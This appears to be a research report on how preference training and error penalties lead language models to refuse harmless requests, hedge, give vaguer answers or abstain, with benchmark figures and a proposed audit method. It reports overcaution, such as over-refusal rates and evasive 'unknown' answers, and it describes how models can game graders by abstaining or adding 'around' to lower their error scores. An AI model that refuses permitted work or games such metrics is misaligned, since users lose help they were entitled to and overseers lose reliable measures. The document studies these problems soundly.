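Needless hedging did more damage at first, but people recovered from it completely. The overconfident answers had a lasting effect and also made people slightly more willing to rely on hedged answers that were wrong. A designer who must err has some reason to err toward hedging, at least where users get feedback as quickly as these people did, which most chatbot users don't.

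Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, found similar risks in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They prompted models to include expressions of confidence in their answers. Of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers, 15% were wrong, compared with 39% and 49% for two Llama models. GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese, where 59% of its expressions of confidence were weakening phrases. But bilingual participants were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English counterpart. People discount hedges where hedging is normal, so they would eventually ignore the hedges of a model that hedged everything.

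### Refusals that spread from safety training

RLHF can also teach a model to say less. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, often with comparisons in which the refusal is the better response. The models then also refuse some harmless requests, which is called over-refusal.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) measured how refusal spreads to harmless prompts in small open models. After safety training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B resisted more than 90% of harmful prompts, but their refusal rate on prompts that only sounded toxic rose above 20%. Over-refusal appeared early in training. The paper proposes that each training step that makes a model more likely to refuse one prompt also changes its response to others, by an amount that depends on how similarly the model processes them. On this account, training a model to refuse a question about killing a person also makes it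 more likely to refuse "How do I kill a stuck process?" Che and colleagues found that errors on hard factual questions similarly made their models stop answering easy ones.

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models trained on correctly labeled examples may still reject harmless queries. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides a typical safety response in the training data into a stock refusal and an explanation of why the request is harmful, and finds that the stock refusal is a significant cause of false refusals. A model can learn to give the stock refusal in response to alarming words without learning the reason for refusing.

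Pushing RLHF too far can also make a model's responses overcautious and excessively redundant, which are two of the symptoms of over-optimization that *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) lists.

Reward models penalize "I'm not entirely sure" and yet reward excessive caution because they learn from many kinds of comparison. Raters tend to reject the hedged answer to a trivia question, but they should prefer a refusal when the request is dangerous. A reward model trained on both kinds of comparison would push the same chatbot toward confidence about capital cities and caution about medicines.

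Over-refusal rates depend heavily on the test. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gave 72 models harmless instructions for a robot that looks after patients. The models refused 11.9% on average, and 44 refused fewer than 10%. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 25.9%, more than other Claude models. Across all 72, refusing harmless instructions was almost unrelated to carrying out harmful ones, so the safer models weren't simply refusing everything.

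A refusal rate alone doesn't show whether a model refuses the right prompts. *RefusalBench* (2026), which uses prompts about biological research, also reports Youden's *J*, the refusal rate on prompts a model should refuse minus the rate on prompts it should answer. A model that refuses 60% of both gets a *J* of zero. Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate of any model tested but a *J* close to zero, meaning it refused both kinds of prompt at about the same rate. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often as Claude Opus 4.7 but had a higher *J*.

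### What developers ask for and what they report

The leading developers' written policies discourage needless caution. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, says that excessive caution has downsides, and the company wants its models to give substantive help instead of hedging everything or refusing whenever they are in doubt.

In the October version of its specification for model behavior, OpenAI (2025) lists expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the harm that errors cause. For some harmful requests it calls for "refusal or safe completion", so the model may still help with the safe part. The specification also ranks its rules. The February 2025 version, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* goes through rule by rule, ranked avoiding factual errors above expressing uncertainty, which was only a guideline.

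Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives some of the most recent figures. A successor followed in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The tests covered 16 sensitive subjects in seven languages, with and without the standing instructions that the company's chat site, claude.ai, adds to every conversation.

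| Model | Harmless requests refused, no instructions | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai | Harmful requests handled safely, no instructions | Harmful requests handled safely, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |

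The instructions made every model safer but also slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. That looks like a good trade for Fable 5.1, which handled almost five percentage points more of the harmful requests safely and refused a third of a percentage point more of the harmless ones.

But these numbers probably understate how often users meet excessive caution. With rates this close to zero, the test can no longer separate the best models. It counts only responses in which the model declined to engage, so an answer full of warnings would pass. Anthropic also ran the test without the separate filters used in the released product, and it acknowledges that its cybersecurity filters still block some harmless requests. A user whose request is blocked gets no answer, just as if the model had refused, but retraining the model wouldn't change what the filters block.

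The evidence doesn't show a steady rise in caution from one generation to the next. The 4.6 models refused more often than other Claude models in the robot test, but Anthropic reported in July that Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, and that its responses were longer and more detailed than desirable in some conversations about reducing harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6 but was slightly more prone to "wet blanket" responses, which have a discouraging or moralizing tone, and to over-refusal on cybersecurity tasks. An error penalty might produce this pattern, but any of the other changes between the two models could equally have caused it.

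None of these figures measures how often models hedge. Training models to reason at length before answering seems to add hedges, as *Reward Bias Substitution* notes, because the reasoning contains expressions of uncertainty that other models rarely produce. But in much of that reasoning the model is working through alternatives, and a hedge there may not appear in the final answer.

### One refusal, three possible reasons

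A chatbot may reply "I can't say" when asked who taught an obscure chemist because it lacks the answer. It may give the same reply when asked what dose of a drug is dangerous, even if it has the answer, because safety training taught it to avoid causing harm. When asked which of two people was forgetful, it may give that reply because it has learned to avoid answers that could offend. More knowledge would help only with the first question, and a larger error penalty could make all three answers worse.

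An evaluator can separate a model's reasons for hedging or refusing by changing one thing at a time. A model that declines out of ignorance will often be wrong when forced to answer, while one that declines because of harm should answer a harmless rewording of the request. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) cites a finding of this kind, that models are less likely to state a probability when the outcome is severe or the user sounds anxious, though neither changes what the model knows about the probability. Similarly, Ulmer and colleagues review evidence that people hedge more with their superiors and when the consequences are serious, to be polite or to avoid blame.

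To test whether a model evades a question to avoid giving offense, an evaluator can ask the same question about different people. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) does this with short stories. In one, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old attend a book club, and the model is asked who was forgetful. The right answer is "unknown" until the story adds that the 22-year-old couldn't remember people's names. After that, "unknown" is evasive because the story contains the answer.

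| Model | Right when the story doesn't say | Right when the story does say |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.6% | 72.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 82.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.9% | 84.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 100% | 89.9% |

A model that always answered "unknown" would score 100% in the first column and zero in the second, so only the two together are informative. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 was marginally more likely to answer "cannot be determined" when naming the right person would confirm a stereotype than when it would contradict one. That is the mark of avoiding offense, since the stories were equally clear in both cases. The effect is small, with a bias score of −0.91%, where zero means no lean either way. (The company tested models without extended reasoning where it could, which may account for some of the differences between rows.)

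On political questions, a model can also avoid offense by giving both sides and committing to neither. Anthropic tests even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of prompts that ask for opposing political positions. Mythos 5.1 refused 2.1% of the prompts, down from 5.1% for Mythos 5, and its even-handedness score rose from 94.9% to 98.3%. The score depends on whether the two responses are comparable in depth and quality, so two equally thin responses might score well. The separate refusal count detects refusals but not thin answers. Acknowledging an opposing view isn't evasive in itself, but it becomes evasive when evidence can settle the user's question.

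Abstentions that reflect ignorance also became less common. On factual questions without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones, so its net score was almost the same. Training may have made the model more willing to answer everything, or several separate changes may have had similar effects by coincidence. An evaluator who pooled all three kinds of refusal would see a less cautious model but couldn't tell which explanation was right.

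### A Korean model trained to be brief

A developer may unintentionally change how readily a model answers. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) describes training Qwen3.8-27B to write shorter, plainer Korean. This stage trained the model to imitate 519 rewritten answers rather than to satisfy human preferences, but it changed the kind of surface features that raters react to. The median response shrank from at least 1,329 characters to 152, and bullet points almost disappeared.

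Han then tested the model on a Korean version of BBQ, using 8,139 questions whose correct answer was "unknown". The original model wrongly named someone on 18.6% of them. To find out whether the new style affected this rate, Han trained further versions on the same prompts with different kinds of answers, three times each. Each run (or "seed") used a different data order and different starting values for the added parameters.

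| Answers the model imitated | Change in answer rate, three seeds (percentage points) | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long originals, with hedges | −1.39, −1.60, −1.60 | −1.53 | 0.21 |
| Originals cut short | −0.58, −0.01, −0.87 | −0.49 | 0.86 |
| Short rewrites in the new style | +1.34, +0.46, +0.65 | +0.82 | 0.88 |
| Short answers that kept their hedges | −0.64, +1.71, −2.52 | −0.48 | 4.23 |

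The new style made the model slightly more likely to answer than the long originals did. The 2.34-point gap held up when Han accounted for many questions sharing the same wording, but two of the three style runs were indistinguishable from the untrained model.

The experiment can't show that removing hedges from the training answers made the model bolder, because the rewritten answers were also shorter. Cutting the original answers short was supposed to isolate the effect of length, but long answers tend to make their claims first and qualify them later, so the cut also reduced the share of answers with hedges from 51.5% to 23.5%. The model trained on the shortened answers still wrote about 1,300 characters.

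The last row was meant to test whether hedges made the difference. If they did, training on short answers that kept their hedges should have made the model more cautious. One run made it much more cautious, one made it slightly more cautious, and one made it answer more often than any other run in the table. These runs spanned 4.23 points, more than any difference Han was trying to explain, and Han leaves the cause unresolved. Training that version only once could have produced an apparently clear finding in either direction. For comparison, running one trained model at a lower numerical precision raised its answer rate by 3.1 points with no further training.

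A later safety stage, which used 2,757 preference pairs on sensitive social situations, had a much larger effect. Stereotyped answers fell by about nine percentage points, almost entirely because the model abstained on more of the ambiguous questions, where abstaining was correct.

Training for brevity also removed content. Han asked for investment advice and counted the required warnings in the answers, such as that investors can lose their principal. The original model gave 27.6% of the warnings and the version trained for brevity gave 6.1%. When Han asked both for answers of the same length, the gap shrank to five percentage points or less, so most of the loss came from writing less. (Han couldn't confirm afterwards which version had produced some of these responses.) A version trained to include the warnings gave 94.5% of them, in responses far shorter than the original model's. Short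 answers can therefore keep important content, but training for brevity alone doesn't reward keeping it.

### What happens when a designer adds an error penalty

Preference training thus pushes different kinds of saying less in different directions, and an error penalty adds to whatever push is already there.

| Way of saying less | Push from preference training | Push from an added error penalty |
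|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" to an ordinary question | Probably against | For, when the model is unsure |
| Hedging a factual answer | Against | For, if hedged errors cost less |
| Giving a coarser answer | Untested in these studies | For |
| Leaving things out | Depends on how the reward model treats length | For |
| Refusing a sensitive request | For, after safety training | For |
| Avoiding an answer that might offend | For, if the comparisons reward it | For, if evasion counts as correct |

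The threshold for abstaining shows how the two pressures combine. Suppose that, on top of the usual scores with a penalty of λ for a wrong answer, the reward model adds *b* points to any answer, right or wrong, compared with declining. The model should then answer when its chance of being right exceeds

(λ − *b*)/(1 + λ)

With a penalty of 3 and no bonus for answering, the confidence threshold is 75%. If raters' preference for answers adds a full point, the threshold drops to 50%, and the model will guess more than the designer intended. On questions that resemble dangerous ones, *b* may be negative because safety training has rewarded refusing more than answering. If *b* is −0.5, the threshold is 87.5%, and if *b* is −1, the model should never answer, however sure it is. The same penalty could therefore be too weak for questions about capital cities and far too strong for questions about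 medicines, and raising λ to fix the first problem would make the second worse.

The raters' dislike of hedging may even be useful. Suppose that *b* is zero, that the reward model deducts 0.6 points for a hedge, and that the checker doesn't penalize hedged errors. With λ at 3, the model does best by answering plainly when it is more than 80% sure, hedging between 60% and 80%, and abstaining below that. Without the deduction, it would do best to hedge every answer it wasn't certain of. So a moderate dislike of hedging can keep hedges meaningful, provided that unhedged errors are penalized.

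The penalty for hedging has to be about right, but nobody chose it for this purpose. If it is larger than the full penalty for an error, the model will never hedge, which is roughly what RLHF without an error penalty encourages. If the checker ignores hedges, the model can lower its penalty only by abstaining, giving a less specific answer or leaving the claim out.

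## Measuring whether a trained model says less

A model that makes fewer mistakes after training may have learned something, or it may be answering less often. *KGHaluBench (2026)* tests models on facts about people, places and things. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly, but Llama hallucinated on about 30.0% of them and Gemma on about 58.7%. Llama abstained on the other 31.2% and Gemma on only 2.5%. This difference in abstention accounts for the whole gap in their hallucination rates.

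### An audit in five steps

To find out what training changed, a developer can compare the trained model with the original one question at a time.

1. Fix a set of questions and keep them out of the training data. Include some that the model knows well, some that it half knows and some that have no answer, and mix short questions with requests for long answers.
2. Record what the original model can answer at each level of detail. Ask each question normally, then ask again for an exact answer with no option to abstain. If the exact answer is wrong, ask for the decade or the country.
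3. Train the model.
4. Ask everything again, in the same words and in both ways.
5. Compare the answers and sort the changes.

The forced answers matter most because they test whether a model can give information that it normally leaves out. Che and colleagues used them to show that their collapsed models could still solve questions the models had stopped answering.

Some answers will change even without training, because a model's samples vary. Running the original model twice on the whole set of questions shows how many. The audit also needs a grader that wasn't used for the reward, since the model may have learned which wrong answers the reward grader accepts.

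| Change | What the auditor sees | Measure | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Right now, but wrong before even when forced | Accuracy when forced to answer | Lucky guesses look like learning |
| Abstained | No answer where there was one before | Coverage and the error rate among attempted answers | Neither shows whether the withheld answers were right |
| Coarsened | "The 1940s" instead of "1947" | Specificity test | Doesn't show whether the model was sure of the year |
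| Hedged | The same claim with "possibly" added | Hedge count | Doesn't show whether the hedges fall on the wrong answers |
| Omitted | Fewer correct claims in a long answer | Detail level | Counts trivial and irrelevant claims |
| Off-topic | Correct claims about something else | Side-by-side comparison for relevance | Judges may prefer longer or more confident answers |

One answer can change in several of these ways, so the auditor should record all of them. For long answers, it helps to list the original model's correct claims and check which ones the trained model still makes. If the trained model replaces a chemist's birthplace with a fact about chemistry, its answer has the same level of detail and factual precision but omits something the user wanted.

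Relevance is harder to measure because it needs a judge. The auditor can show the judge pairs of answers without revealing which model wrote each one, present each pair in both orders, and ask only which answers the question better. The auditor can also plant a few answers that drift off topic to check whether the judge notices them.

Coverage should likewise be split by whether a model ought to answer the question. *Know2Guess (2026)* counts abstentions separately on questions a model should answer and on those it should decline. Qwen3-8B declined every question it should have declined, but also 36% of those it should have answered. Qwen3.5-9B declined 92% of the questions it should have declined and only 6% of those it should have answered. This makes Qwen3.5-9B the better choice for most purposes, even though Qwen3-8B scores higher on the questions a model should decline.

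### Testing for specificity

*Can Language Models Be Specific?* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2022) measured coarseness directly by giving models a sentence with a gap, such as "Toronto is located in ___", and comparing the probabilities of two true answers, Ontario and Canada. Across more than 20,000 such pairs, the models of the time gave the more specific answer the higher probability only about 60% of the time. People asked to pick the more specific answer of a pair were right 97% of the time.

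Running a test like this before and after training would show whether a model had shifted toward broader answers. But narrow terms are often rare words, so a program can score well just by picking the rarer word. One that always did so chose the more specific answer for 86% of birthplaces and 95% of locations, without any information about either. The test also requires access to the model's probabilities. And because both answers in each pair are true, a model that had started giving specific answers without good grounds would do well on it, so an auditor would still have to check whether the model's specific answers were correct.

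### "I have no comment"

TruthfulQA, an early test published by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans in 2022, scores truth and informativeness separately. Its questions invite common misconceptions. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "I have no comment" to every question would get a perfect score for truth and zero for informativeness.

Average truthfulness and average informativeness don't show how often the same answer is both. If a model says "I have no comment" to half of the questions and gives detailed false answers to the rest, it is truthful 50% of the time and informative 50% of the time, but none of its answers is both. Reporting the share of answers that are both truthful and informative avoids this problem. That share can still miss a loss of detail, because a grader may count "the 1940s" and "1947" as equally informative.

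### How benchmarks grade a vague answer

Newer benchmarks for short questions grade abstentions separately. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. It sorts answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted. AA-Omniscience, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, is the 2025 index on which only 3 of 36 models scored above zero. It adds a grade for partially correct answers. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) say this grade is meant for accurate answers at the wrong level of detail.

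Both papers include the grading model's instructions, with examples. Several examples concern answers that are true but incomplete or imprecise.

| Test | Correct answer | Reply | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 120k citations | "around 100k" | Not attempted |
| SimpleQA | 120k citations | "100k" | Incorrect |
| SimpleQA | Malia and Sasha | One is Malia, unsure about the other | Not attempted |
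| SimpleQA | Malia and Sasha | "Malia" | Incorrect |
| AA-Omniscience | 24.8 | "25" | Partially correct |
| AA-Omniscience | Version 1.5.0 | "1.5" | Incorrect |
| AA-Omniscience | Carl Ginet | Doesn't know, perhaps Goldman or Ginet | Not attempted |

SimpleQA grades most vague answers the same as "I don't know", so a model that moves from a wrong year to the right decade appears to have abstained. Adding "around" to a wrong answer of "100k" also turns it from an error into a non-answer. The grader would probably still accept "around 120k" as correct, since its instructions allow hedging when the correct answer is included. A model trained against this grader could therefore avoid being marked wrong on numbers by putting "around" before all of them.

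AA-Omniscience gives partial answers no points, but their effect depends on which of its figures one reads. The main score, which the firm now calls the net score, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. The hallucination rate is

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

so a model lowers it by replacing a wrong answer with either a partial answer or none. Partial answers aren't a clean measure of coarseness, however, because the grader also uses that grade for answers with too much detail, such as "28.1 million" where the expected answer is 28.

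Researchers also write their own graders for the same questions. The grader in *Cortex (2026)* counts a SimpleQA answer as not attempted if it is too vague to make a factual claim, and as incorrect if it is incomplete. An answer that gives a decade instead of a date could reasonably get either grade. Scores from before and after training are therefore comparable only if the same grader produced both.

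SimpleQA's combined score has a different weakness, which is that it rewards guessing. It is an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. One more guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right exceeds roughly half the current F-score, so a model with an F-score of 40% gains by guessing when it is only about 20% sure. This threshold is lower than the 50% that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues warn about. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer avoids this problem.

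### Reading the 2026 results

On November 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. With leaders near 50, refusing everything no longer comes close to winning. In 2025 it would have scored zero and ranked fourth of the 36 models. (The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000, without many that had become too easy.)

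The ranking depends on the measure. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and its net score implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong and left 10% unanswered or partly answered. Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% and its net score imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and left more than a third unanswered or partly answered. Carbon ranks higher on net score because a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds. If a wrong answer subtracted less than about half a point, Fable would rank higher.

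Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Its net score was at most 46, so it can't have answered more than about 49% of the questions correctly, roughly 20 points below Fable. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of the model's gain on the firm's Intelligence Index to a lower hallucination rate. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of that index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. A program that only said "I don't know" would earn the full 5%, a third of what this test contributes to the index.

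The hallucination rate can be misleading on its own. In September, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, as having the lowest rate, 1%. To score that low, it must have declined or only partly answered nearly every question it didn't get right.

A model can also improve by making fewer errors, even if it knows nothing new. Between Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the score that Artificial Analysis reported in early 2026 rose from 16 to 33, while accuracy slipped from 56% to 55%. By the formula, wrong answers fell from about 40% of the questions to 22%. A designer would want an error penalty to reduce wrong answers like this, with almost no net loss of right ones. But these figures don't show whether the newer model declined the questions its predecessor got wrong or gave coarser answers to them, which an audit would record separately.

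### Do hedges fall on the wrong answers?

A model may hedge more often because it has learned to hedge its doubtful answers, or because it now hedges everything. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the hedges models add without being asked distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They gave five open models 142 factual questions, each both in full and without saying who or what it was about. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

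| | Complete question | Subject missing |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Answered wrongly | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Asked for clarification or declined | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Error rate among attempted answers | 39.1% | 52.0% |

The second row shows that tracking only how often a model is wrong can be misleading. Removing essential information made the models' answers much less reliable, but the share of questions they answered wrongly fell by four points because they attempted fewer. Reporting coverage with the error rate among attempted questions reveals both the drop in attempts and the loss of reliability.

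Clarifying questions were often the right response here. When the models answered incomplete questions instead, they mentioned an assumption or the missing context only 5.7% of the time. Wrong answers contained a hedge 27.3% of the time for incomplete questions and 22.3% for complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Across both versions, 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. Hedges carried some information, since hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. But the models hedged so rarely that discarding every hedged answer would lower the error rate only from about 44% to 40%.

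Sadi and colleagues summarize this with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the measure Yona and colleagues used for internal confidence. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds less sure than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the wording doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

We can nearly reproduce the researchers' result from two figures. The models hedged 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. If we pair a random wrong answer with a random right one, the chance that only the wrong one is hedged is 0.247 × 0.889, or 0.22. In about 70% of pairs, both answers are hedged or neither is. Counting each of these ties as half adds 0.35, for a total of 0.57. The researchers got 0.56 using three levels of certainty instead of two. The result is weak mostly because the wording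 is equally sure in most pairs.

An audit can use AUROC to tell whether training has made a model hedge everything or only its doubtful answers. The hedge count rises in both cases, but AUROC rises only if the model hedges its doubtful answers, and falls to 0.5 if it hedges everything.

The models in this study ran with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting and had instructions to answer concisely, which may have discouraged hedging. Words such as "likely" and "generally" didn't count as hedges, so some of the 75.3% were less blunt than the figure suggests. Fourteen questions referred to answer options that the models never saw. Leaving out these questions lowered the error rates to 34.1% and 48.8%, but the gap between the two versions remained.

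The researchers also found a serious mistake in their grading. The two graders agreed on 92.5% of the answers they both checked for correctness, but both had marked many requests for clarification as errors. A later review relabeled 247 of the 1,420 factual answers as abstentions. Without that correction, the models would have seemed to guess far more often than they did. Graders can agree and still misapply the intended categories, so an auditor should read a sample of the answers under each label.

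The study also suggests that an auditor should hold the description of the user constant. Answers to medical questions grew by about 45% when users said they were a patient, a physician or a researcher, so a change in how the test describes the user could look like a change in the level of detail. Claiming expertise did not reduce safety warnings.

In another test, the models filled in pronouns for workers in four occupations. They avoided "he" and "she" 74.2% of the time. When they used one, they chose "she" for nurses 117 times out of 118 and "he" for engineers 73 times out of 74. Vague answers can hide bias as well as ignorance, so an auditor may need to make a model choose to detect the bias.

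### Two models with the same error rate

Two hypothetical models show how these measures work together. Both were trained from the same original model, and both have half its error rate among attempted answers. Model A improved by learning facts, while Model B learned none and just stopped answering some of the questions the original model had answered. The counts are for 1,000 questions.

| | Original | Model A | Model B |
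|---|---|---|---|
| Exact and right | 480 | 680 | 320 |
| Coarse but true | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong | 400 | 200 | 120 |
| Declined | 100 | 100 | 460 |
| **Error rate among attempted answers** | 44% | 22% | 22% |
| Coverage | 90% | 90% | 54% |
| Hallucination rate, as in AA-Omniscience | 77% | 63% | 18% |
| Net score | 8 | 48 | 20 |
| Exact and right when forced to answer | 52% | 71% | 52% |

The hallucination rate makes Model B look far better than Model A. The net score ranks them correctly, but it improved for both. A developer who had trained only Model B would see it rise from 8 to 20 and might conclude that the model knew more. Coverage and the number of exact answers show that Model B says less, and the last row shows that it knows just as much as before.

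Model B gave 160 fewer exact right answers and 280 fewer wrong ones, which is a good trade if an error does more than about 0.57 times as much harm as a right answer does good. (This leaves out any value in its 80 extra coarse answers.) When forced to give exact answers to the 560 questions that it declined or answered coarsely, it gets 200 of them (36%) right.

Two very different models could have that average. If Model B has about a 36% chance on each of those questions, withholding answers is sensible at any penalty of 1 or more. If it would almost certainly get 200 of them right and has no chance on the others, it is withholding correct answers. To distinguish these cases, the auditor can force the model to answer each question repeatedly, group the questions by how often it gets them right, and check coverage in each group.

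### Isolating the effect of a penalty

An audit shows what changed during training but not what caused it. Model B might have become cautious because of the penalty, the choice of questions, a safety stage or more training. To isolate the penalty's effect, a developer would train copies of the same model on the same prompts, in the same order and for the same number of steps, varying only the penalty. One copy would get a right-or-wrong reward with no penalty, and the others would lose 1, 3 or 9 points for each error.

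The developer should train each version several times with different random seeds, because Han's repeated runs of a single version differed more from one another than the training methods did. The developer should also decide in advance when to stop training, because picking each version's best-looking checkpoint could hide a collapse or exaggerate one.

If the penalty makes models withhold correct answers they could give, coverage and specificity should fall as the penalty grows, while accuracy when the models are forced to answer stays about the same. If the penalty helps models learn, their forced-answer accuracy should rise. That accuracy could also fall, because a model that stops answering during training gets no more practice at answering.

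Making all the versions write answers of equal length before comparing them would be a mistake, because shorter answers may be one of the effects the experiment is meant to measure. The developer can first report the amount of detail per answer, then compare answers of similar length to see how much of the lost detail comes from writing less.

Training every version both with and without a reward model based on human preferences would show how that reward interacts with the penalty. Raters' preference for confident answers could cancel a small penalty, which would then seem harmless in a chatbot but still make a model trained without that reward answer less. Further runs could keep the penalty and add credit for specific answers. If coverage and exact answers recover while forced accuracy stays the same, the model had been withholding answers because of the scoring.
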